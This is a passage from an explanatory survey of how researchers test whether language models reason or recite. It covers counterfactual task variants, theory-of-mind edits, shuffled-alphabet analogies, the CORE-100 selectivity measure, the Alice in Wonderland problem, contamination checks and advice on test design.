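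A tester can separate these possibilities by changing something, such as the wording, that would not help a model without the ability. The models that solved more altered puzzles after researchers moved the puzzles to a new setting must have been able to solve at least some of the ones they had failed. Llama 3 counted better after being told not to rely on prior knowledge, which supports a similar conclusion.

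The distinction is open to abuse, because someone can always claim that a model would have succeeded with a better prompt. Nobody can try every prompt, so nobody can refute the claim unless its defenders say beforehand which prompts and how much reasoning they will allow. An ability that appears only with a particular wording may also be of little use to someone who doesn't know that wording. People could then agree on the facts and still disagree about whether to call it an ability.

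### "Reasoning or Reciting?"

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tried to rule out one of these explanations, that the model had not understood the change. They took 11 tasks that models did well and changed the usual conditions but not the general method for solving them. For each changed condition, they added a comprehension check, an easier question whose answer is different under the usual condition. The table gives some of the tasks.

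| Task | Usual condition | Altered condition | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | Give the next whole number |
| Running and writing programs | Python, which counts list positions from 0 | An invented language that counts from 1 | Run very simple programs |
| Locating objects | Ordinary compass directions | Swapped or rotated directions | Give the new directions |
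| Judging chess openings | Ordinary starting positions | Knights and bishops swapped | Say where these pieces start |
| Placing fingers for guitar chords | Standard tuning | One or two strings retuned | Name the first three notes on each string |

In base 9, for example, the digits run from 0 to 8, and the number after 28 is 30. To add 25 and 36, start with 5 plus 6, which is eleven, or one nine and two ones. The last digit is therefore 2, and 1 carries over to give 62. A model that answers 61 has added in base 10. If the same model correctly gives 30 as the number after 28 in base 9, then it doesn't ignore the instruction or treat it as a misprint in every context.

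The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and the second-largest version of PaLM 2, all from 2023. The models consistently did much worse under the altered conditions, with or without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks, so misunderstanding the instructions does not explain most of its drop in performance. In a drawing task, it passed a check that involved turning a straight line but did not turn a house or a penguin as instructed. The weaker models often failed the checks too, which makes their scores harder to interpret.

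A model that passes a check can apply the new condition once, in a simple case, but it may not keep applying it through a longer problem. Someone who understands base 9 can still slip back into base 10 partway through a sum, and the models that misread programs with swapped symbols may have made a similar mistake.

On most of the altered tasks that Wu and colleagues tested, the models did better than chance, and those that did well under the usual conditions tended to do well under the altered ones. Both findings suggest that some of what the models had learned carried over. But the models added better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so this looks like an effect of frequency. As the numbers got longer, GPT-4's accuracy also fell more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases, as we would expect if it had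 memorised parts of ordinary addition. The researchers did not conclude that the models only recited, and they describe reasoning and reciting as the ends of a continuum.

Giving GPT-4 up to 16 solved addition problems narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gain levelled off as the number of examples approached 16, so more would probably not have helped much.

The altered tasks may also have been harder in ways unrelated to familiarity. Base 11 has an extra digit symbol, and sums in base 9 have more digits on average. Another task was to name a note from a well-known tune in an unusual key. Musicians often do this by recalling the tune in its usual key and then converting the note, which adds a step.

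Wu and colleagues suggest that people would succeed at the altered tasks given enough time, but they did not test any people. Their results are for models that are now more than three years old. Gemini 2.5 Pro has since solved nearly all of the short programs with swapped symbols, so a large drop in accuracy under altered conditions is not inevitable for language models.

### Theory-of-mind tests

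Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what others believe, want and know. Psychologists often test children for it with stories about false beliefs. In one, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. Mark then moves the cat to a box. A child who understands that John's belief is out of date will say that John thinks the cat is still in the basket.

In early 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that language models did about as well as nine-year-olds on stories that test theory of mind. He argued that either the models have a theory of mind or psychologists have to reconsider the validity of tests they have used on children for decades, and he accepted the first option.

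In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) replied to Kosinski by editing his stories and giving them to the same version of GPT-3.5. In one original story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe that it contains chocolate. Ullman's edits give her a reason not to believe this. The table shows the probabilities GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" and "popcorn" as endings to two sentences about Sam.

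| Version of the story | "She believes that the bag is full of" | "She loves eating" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% / 0% | 82% / 14% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% / 0% | 36% / 58% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% / 0% | 78% / 15% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | 97% / 2% | 81% / 13% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% / 10% | 63% / 35% |

The story about the cat gave similar results. GPT-3.5 gave a 94% probability that John thinks the cat is still in its original place when both containers were transparent, and 97% when the cat was on the containers rather than in them. When Ullman asked about Mark, who had moved the cat himself, the model gave the original place a 99% probability. Mark's belief is no harder to work out than John's, so this is the clearest sign that the model followed the pattern of the familiar story.

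Other edits are less convincing. If Sam can neither read nor see inside the bag, she has no reason to believe it contains chocolate or popcorn, so neither word correctly completes the sentence GPT-3.5 had to finish. In the version with a transparent bag, Sam still reads the label, and a reader may wonder why the story mentions this if the label doesn't matter. The new versions of the cat story still say that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which hints at a false belief.

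GPT-3.5 took some account of the bag being transparent. In the sentence about what Sam loves eating, the odds of chocolate to popcorn fell from about 6 to 1 to about 0.6 to 1, though in the sentence about her belief they hardly changed. Ullman discovered, when he had to correct an earlier version of his paper, that an extra space before "Sam finds the bag" made chocolate the more probable ending again in the sentence about what she loves eating. These results are strong evidence that GPT-3.5 used the information unreliably, and weaker evidence that it couldn't use it at all.

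Ullman argues that a few such failures should outweigh many successes. If a machine answered a hundred easy multiplications correctly, such as 5 × 5, but got 213 × 261 completely wrong, we would suspect that it had memorised the easy answers and never learned to multiply, rather than give it a score of 99%.

213 × 261 is a persuasive example because the answer can't easily be memorised and a machine that had the general method should compute it easily. But a person who knows the method may also get it wrong without pen and paper. A single failure can refute the claim that a system always applies a general method. To show that the system has no such method, we also have to rule out a slip, a lack of working space and interference from a stronger habit.

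Ullman answers Kosinski's dilemma by arguing that a test can be valid for people and still leave doubt about a machine that passes it. When we judge whether someone has a theory of mind, we also consider how they are likely to have produced their answers. Unlike a child, a language model may have read thousands of false-belief stories. Using prior knowledge this way is reasonable, but it lets people with different views about how language models work draw different conclusions from the same scores.

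*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) reports that models did significantly better when the stories spelled out inferences that people make without being told. The story about the bag, for example, might say that Sam looks at the transparent bag and recognises the popcorn. The paper concludes that a model can fail a theory-of-mind test without lacking the capacity. The improvement suggests that the models could reason from what Sam had seen to what she believed. However, working out what people can see from where they stand is arguably part of having a theory of mind, and the models did not have to do it because the added sentences stated the answer.

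A model can also identify a character's belief correctly but not use it to predict the character's actions. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, describes a story in which Mary picks up a can of mouldy crisps in a supermarket. Models correctly answer that Mary doesn't know the crisps are mouldy, but often predict that she will report the mould instead of paying. A tester who asked only one of these questions would reach a conclusion about whether the model understood the story that depended on which question they chose.

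*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, reports that Kosinski later wrote 40 new tasks, on which GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-olds. It also describes a 2024 comparison in which GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and outperformed them on irony. But the comparison used tasks from earlier publications, which GPT-4 had probably seen in training. The survey raises the possibility that transparency is hard to understand for a system that learns only from text. If so, the transparent containers are a poor test of whether such a system can reason about beliefs.

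The most recent results suggest that the problem is smaller but still exists. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) tested models that reason at length, including DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. They failed completely on only two kinds of alteration, the transparent containers (Ullman's 2A) and the change from "in" to "on" (2B). In one of these cases, Claude described the altered story as "a classic false belief task" in the summary of its reasoning and predicted a false belief about where a flower was.

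That phrase looks like direct evidence of a default error. The paper considers this explanation but prefers another, that the edit is trivial only to someone who can picture the scene. It concludes more generally that the models can solve the problems but do not reliably find the right line of reasoning. A simple experiment could separate the two explanations by asking the model what a person can see in the same room, in a story where nobody leaves and nothing moves. If the model answers correctly, it can work out the scene, so the familiar story is the more likely cause of the error. A wrong answer would mean that the model has difficulty with the scene rather than with beliefs.

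### Analogies with an altered alphabet

Letter-string analogies have led to a similar dispute. If "abc" changes to "abd", then "ijk" would usually change to "ijl", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared people with a version of GPT-3 on several kinds of analogy, including visual pattern puzzles converted to text. GPT-3 matched or surpassed people in most settings without any training on the tasks. The researchers took this as evidence that analogical reasoning had emerged from training on text.

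Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell challenged this claim in *Using counterfactual tasks to evaluate the generality of analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They shuffled the alphabet to make the problems less like the training text. Suppose an alphabet begins f, q, b, t, m. If "fqb" changes to "fqt", then "qbt" should change to "qbm", because m follows t in this alphabet. A model that answers "qbu" has used the ordinary alphabet, where u follows t. In their view, an ability that depends on the ordinary alphabet is not a general ability to reason by analogy.

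Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They say their critics misunderstood some of the original test materials, and present evidence that language models can also solve problems with shuffled alphabets.

The two sides may disagree more about what counts as an ability than about the results. Webb and colleagues claim that models can generalise to the altered problems, which can be true even if models solve fewer of them than of the ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues found both this ability and the lower success rate in most of their tasks. Lewis and Mitchell ask whether models do as well with an unfamiliar alphabet as with a familiar one, and a model can fall short of that standard while solving many of the problems.

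An incorrect answer also doesn't show which step went wrong. The solver has to recognise that the last letter moves one place along, and then find the next letter in an unfamiliar list. Only the first step is reasoning by analogy. The second resembles counting, which early GPT-4 did badly even on plain lists of letters. A comprehension check could test the second step separately by asking which letter follows t in the new alphabet. If a model can't answer this, its failure on "qbt" is weak evidence about its ability to reason by analogy. If it correctly answers m and still writes "qbu", it has made a default error. A different wrong letter, such as the one two places along, would suggest a mistake in finding the position instead.

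## What a right answer shows and how tests can be built

A correct answer to an anomalous scenario can be as hard to interpret as a wrong one. A model that solves a famous puzzle may remember the solution. A model that recommends driving to the car wash may have worked out that the car has to be there, but it may instead recommend driving whenever someone asks whether to walk or drive, or it may have learned the answer from online discussions of the question.

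Changing the errand helps distinguish between these explanations. If the user wants to buy a gift card at the same car wash, the car can stay at home and walking is the better choice. A model that took account of the car should now recommend walking, while one that always recommends driving, or has learned to answer "drive" to any question about a car wash, will still recommend driving.

### Pairs that differ in one fact

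CORE-100, which Li and colleagues released with their study of the car wash question, contains 100 such pairs. In the first version of each scenario, an unstated requirement makes the tempting option fail. In the second, a small edit removes the requirement and makes the tempting option the better choice. One pair changes only "couch" to "lamp", since a person can carry a lamp but not a couch. The two versions differ in length by at most two words.

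The researchers drafted the scenarios with Claude, but people decided which ones to keep. Five trained annotators judged every version, and nobody saw two versions of the same scenario in the same round. A pair qualified only if at least four of the five agreed on the better choice for each version and two auditors agreed that only the intended fact had changed. The prompts also had to sound natural, but the researchers lowered the minimum rating from 4 to 3 out of 5 because no scenario would have passed otherwise. They made this change based only on the ratings, before querying any model.

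Ten models then chose between two labelled options, seven times for each prompt. The researchers preregistered the main analysis, meaning they put on record beforehand which comparisons they would make.

Let the cautious option be the one that respects the requirement, such as driving to the car wash. p_A is the probability that the model chooses this option when the requirement applies, and p_R is the probability that it chooses the same option when the requirement is gone. Selectivity is the difference:

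S = p_A − p_R

The balanced score is the average accuracy on the two versions:

½ [p_A + (1 − p_R)] = (1 + S) / 2

A model that always chooses the cautious option has a p_A of 1 and a p_R of 1, so its selectivity is 0 and its balanced score is 0.5, the same as guessing at random. It would still get a perfect score on a test of only questions like the car wash one.

| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Balanced score |
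|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
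| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, so it ranks first on p_A alone. But it also chose the cautious option in 18% of its attempts when the requirement was gone. Its selectivity is therefore about 0.82 (1.00 − 0.18), and its balanced score is about 0.91 (1.82 / 2), which puts it fourth. In 19 of the 100 pairs, it usually chose the cautious option both with and without the requirement.

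Subtracting the balanced score from p_A shows when the usual kind of test flatters a model:

p_A − (1 + S) / 2 = ½ [p_R − (1 − p_A)]

The right side is positive if the model applies absent requirements more often than it misses real ones. This was true of all ten models, and p_A exceeded the balanced score by 0.04 to 0.11. The researchers preregistered this comparison, and all ten differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The new ranking is less certain because the 95% interval for Claude's selectivity (0.74 to 0.89) overlaps the intervals of all three models above it.

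Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters. The human figure overstates how selective people are, however, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios and discarded those on which people disagreed.

The balanced score also gives both errors the same weight, although their consequences can differ greatly. Someone who follows bad advice to walk to the car wash arrives without the car, while someone who needlessly drives to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel. A developer might reasonably accept a somewhat higher p_R to get a p_A of 1.

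High selectivity doesn't prove that a model reasoned about the requirement. "Couch" probably appears near words about vans and deliveries more often than "lamp" does, so a model that had learned only this association could also switch its answer. Li and colleagues therefore define selectivity by the answers a model gives and make no claim about how it arrives at them.

The original problem persists. In the 16 pairs that require an object to be at the destination, the average p_A was 0.73, compared with at least 0.92 for every other type of requirement. GPT-5.4 scored 0.47 on these pairs and Llama 4 Scout 0.28. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on the car, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 got all 16 pairs right. It had passed Opper's test within days of the first post about the car wash, too early to have learned the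 answer from the discussion that followed.

### Prompts and graders

An instruction that makes a model more cautious in general will raise its accuracy on questions with a hidden requirement, so it can be mistaken for a remedy. Li and colleagues tried three instructions on four of the models: to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal requires, and to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations improved selectivity by a statistically significant amount, a gain of 0.04 when DeepSeek R1 was told to break the goal into steps.

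A fourth instruction asked the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the prompt was unavailable. This barely changed DeepSeek R1's p_A but raised its p_R by 0.31, so its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. A test without the second version of each scenario would not have detected this harm.

On the researchers' earlier benchmark of 500 prompts, telling GPT-5.4 to list the conditions raised the share of prompts it answered correctly all ten times from 65.8% to 74.8%. On CORE-100, the same instruction lowered the model's selectivity by 0.04. Extra caution can't fully explain the discrepancy, because GPT-5.4 also improved on the earlier benchmark's prompts without a requirement. The two benchmarks differ in format, grading and how closely their prompts match, and Li and colleagues say they can't attribute the discrepancy to any one of these differences.

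For Llama 4 Scout, the earlier benchmark's overall score was misleading. The instruction raised the overall score from 51.2% to 57.8%, but the whole gain came from prompts without a hidden requirement. On prompts with a hidden requirement, the score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

A language model used as a judge can make the same error that the test is designed to detect in other models. Many studies use such a judge and tell it what each question is meant to test. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 responses whose choices a simple program could read, so they already knew the correct grades. The judge graded all 480 correctly when it saw only the question, the correct answer and the response. When it also received the requirement from the first version of the scenario, it marked as wrong 95 of the 96 correct answers to prompts that no longer included that requirement.

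### The Alice in Wonderland problem

The choice of numbers can also decide whether a model seems able to solve a problem. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used a simple template they called the Alice in Wonderland problem. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model has to work out how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also her brother's sister. They tested four versions at least 30 times each for every model and type of prompt.

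A 2023 GPT-4 model was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. Someone who tried only one version of the problem would have concluded that GPT-4 could solve it or that it couldn't, depending on the version. Its average of 48% is far from its accuracy on either one. GPT-4o averaged 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%, while most of the other models the researchers first tested stayed below 40%.

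On the versions that models did poorly on, the most common answer was M, the number of sisters stated in the prompt, so taking the most common of many answers would not have helped. Repeating a stated number resembles a default error, since a question about how many sisters someone has usually calls for the number next to the word "sisters". But the researchers did not measure the probability the models assigned to that answer beforehand.

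As controls, they kept the first sentence and changed the question:

- "How many brothers does Alice's sister have?" The answer is N, which the prompt already states.
- "How many siblings does Alice have?" The answer is N + M.
- "How many girls are there in total?" The answer is M + 1, as in the original problem.

The researchers chose the numbers so that the correct answers were still 7, 3, 5 and 2, as in the original versions. Models that had failed almost completely on the original problem did well on all three controls, and the large swings disappeared. So the errors did not come from misreading the numbers, bad arithmetic or failing to recognise Alice as a girl. That leaves the step of looking at the family from the brother's position, which none of the controls requires.

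Two of the four versions mention the brothers first and two the sisters, so word order, and not only the numbers, may account for some of the swings. A later, harder problem about circles of colleagues avoids this by changing only one number between versions. OpenAI's o1-preview, which had solved the researchers' other versions almost perfectly, scored below 60% with one number and above 80% with another. Some of that gap could be chance, but o1-mini's scores varied much more.

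Models that reason at length did better on average but were still erratic. DeepSeek R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500 but 58.8% on a version about male and female friends. A smaller model trained on R1's reasoning scored 94.3% on MATH-500 but 0.3% on that version. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers describe the small variety of their problems as a key limitation.

The weaker models in the study also sometimes made several errors that happened to lead to the right number. The researchers read the responses and removed these cases from the scores. Reading responses is practical for short solutions in plain language, but most large benchmarks grade only the final answer.

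### Questions that become known

Nezhurina and colleagues published the problem about Alice in May 2024. In June, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved nearly all of the published versions, including one with Bob in place of Alice. But it did badly on an extended version that the researchers had not yet published. In one example, Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters, and Bob has six brothers. The question is how many brothers Alice has, and the answer is seven, Bob and his six brothers.

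To see whether training on the published problem could produce this pattern, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples made from the template. Its accuracy rose from near zero to nearly 100% on most versions of the original problem. It also solved the version with Bob, but it still did badly on the extended problem.

This shows only that exposure to the problem could explain Claude's results. The gap between publication and release was only about a month. The extended problem may also just be harder for Claude models, since Claude 3 Opus did badly on it too, and Anthropic released that model in March, before the problem was public. A stronger test would compare how much each model's accuracy differs between the two problems. If the difference were much larger for models trained after publication than before it, exposure would be the likely cause.

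Another method is to test whether a model recognises the exact wording of a question. *CresOWLve* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles that call for creative use of general knowledge, describes such a check on 580 questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered correctly in Russian but not in English. The researchers had another model reword each question in three ways and gave Gemini multiple-choice quizzes about the wording. One quiz contained only reworded versions, which showed whether Gemini favoured a particular position in the list. They concluded that the questions were probably in Gemini's training data. Because they selected questions on which Gemini did better in Russian, we can't infer how common such exposure is in the rest of the benchmark.

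However, published solutions do not always help a model. In *AICrypto* (2025), models tended to do worse on the 85 cryptography challenges with official solutions online than on the 65 without. This is evidence against a large effect of exposure, unless organisers mainly publish solutions to the harder challenges. In *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark on designing instruments for neutron research, Claude Sonnet 5 could write out one of the 16 scored reference designs from memory but failed the task that this design solves.

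The fine-tuned Llama model provides good evidence that publicity can turn a failure into a success. The evidence that this has happened in commercial models is suggestive, and proof would require access to the training data. Checks also go out of date. According to *UNVEILING* (2025), a study of linguistics puzzles, its own check can't rule out that later models learned from the public puzzles.

### Designing a test

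No single comparison can rule out all of these explanations. The table lists those that a thorough test would include.

| Comparison | Explanation it tests | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original and altered version | The model can't handle this kind of problem at all | Finding an edit that gives a new, clear answer |
| Altered and context-shifted version | The altered problem is hard in itself | Checking that the new wording hasn't changed the difficulty |
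| Deciding fact present and removed | The model prefers one answer whatever the facts | Writing and validating twice as many prompts |
| Published and unpublished items | The model has learned this particular item | Writing new items and keeping them private |
| Models and people | The question is ambiguous or badly worded | Recruiting and paying raters |
| Thinking mode off and on | The model needs more room to work out the answer | More tokens and more test runs |

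A test can combine several of these comparisons in four prompts. In the original chameleon puzzle, the groups of 13, 15 and 17 can never all become the same colour, but changing 13 to 15 makes it possible. In the version with football fans, 29 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 33 Chelsea fans can't all end up supporting one team, but they can if there are 31 Spurs fans instead of 29.

A tester can then calculate selectivity separately for chameleons and for fans, as the probability of "yes" when two groups are equal minus the probability of "yes" when they aren't. Suppose that, over many puzzles, selectivity is 0.2 for chameleons and 0.8 for fans. A fixed preference for "yes" or "no" would make both figures zero. The logic is the same in both settings, so resemblance to the famous chameleon puzzle is the best explanation for the difference. If selectivity were 0.2 in both settings, the model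 would have trouble with the problem itself.

The tester should also ask for a list of meetings that would make everyone support the same team, because such a list is easy to check and hard to get right by accident. o1 answered the altered chameleon puzzle correctly, but its argument didn't support its conclusion. A yes-or-no test would have counted that answer as a success.

Tests should report accuracy on the original and altered versions separately, as well as the balanced score. On the riddles that Fascendini and colleagues used, Claude Opus 4.6 and the Princeton adults both averaged about 66% across the two versions, but Claude did much better on the originals and the adults did much better on the altered riddles.

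Removing a fact sometimes makes a question unanswerable rather than reversing its answer, and the right response is then to say so. *Load-Bearing Context* tests this on 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, deleting one example sentence from each. In a puzzle about the ancient language Pali, two questions depend on the word "hoti", meaning "is", which appears in only one example. Despite instructions not to answer if the information was insufficient, three leading models rarely declined and often still gave the correct answer.

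Those correct answers suggest that the models had another source of information, such as a memory of the puzzle or some knowledge of the language. But the researchers counted a word as lost if its exact form appeared nowhere else in the examples. A solver can sometimes reconstruct such a word from related forms, so some of the questions may still have been answerable. A tester who deletes a fact should have people attempt the reduced version to check that they can't work out the fact from what remains.

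Altered versions of a task can be hard or even impossible to make. In specialised fields, a small change often leaves the solution unchanged or makes the task unsolvable. In *NeutronGym*, each change had to make the known design fail while a corrected design still passed. Its researchers found a suitable change for three tasks and none for the other nine.

Human validation also takes a lot of work. Over three rounds, Li and colleagues collected 20 ratings for each scenario they tested, and some scenarios went through more than one round. That comes to about 3,600 ratings for 100 usable pairs. Even so, the 95% intervals for most models' selectivity extend about 0.07 in each direction. Halving their width would take about 400 pairs. A human baseline for altered puzzles should also record who already knows the original, because only those people have a familiar answer to set aside.

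Unpublished items lose their value with use, because sending a question to a commercial model also sends it to the company that runs the model, and an outside tester can't verify what happens to it afterwards. One solution is to publish some of the items, so that others can examine their quality, and keep a matched set private. If later models scored much higher on the published items, that would be a sign that they had been exposed to them. The private items should cover several templates with varied numbers, since the results on the question about Alice and her brothers show how misleading a single version can be.

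Finally, researchers have to report the thinking setting and how much reasoning they allowed the model. CORE-100 used each provider's default, so its ranking compares complete products rather than models under equal conditions. Li and colleagues did not vary the amount of reasoning. Longer reasoning could raise p_A by helping a model identify a requirement, but it could equally raise p_R by giving the model more chances to infer one that isn't there.
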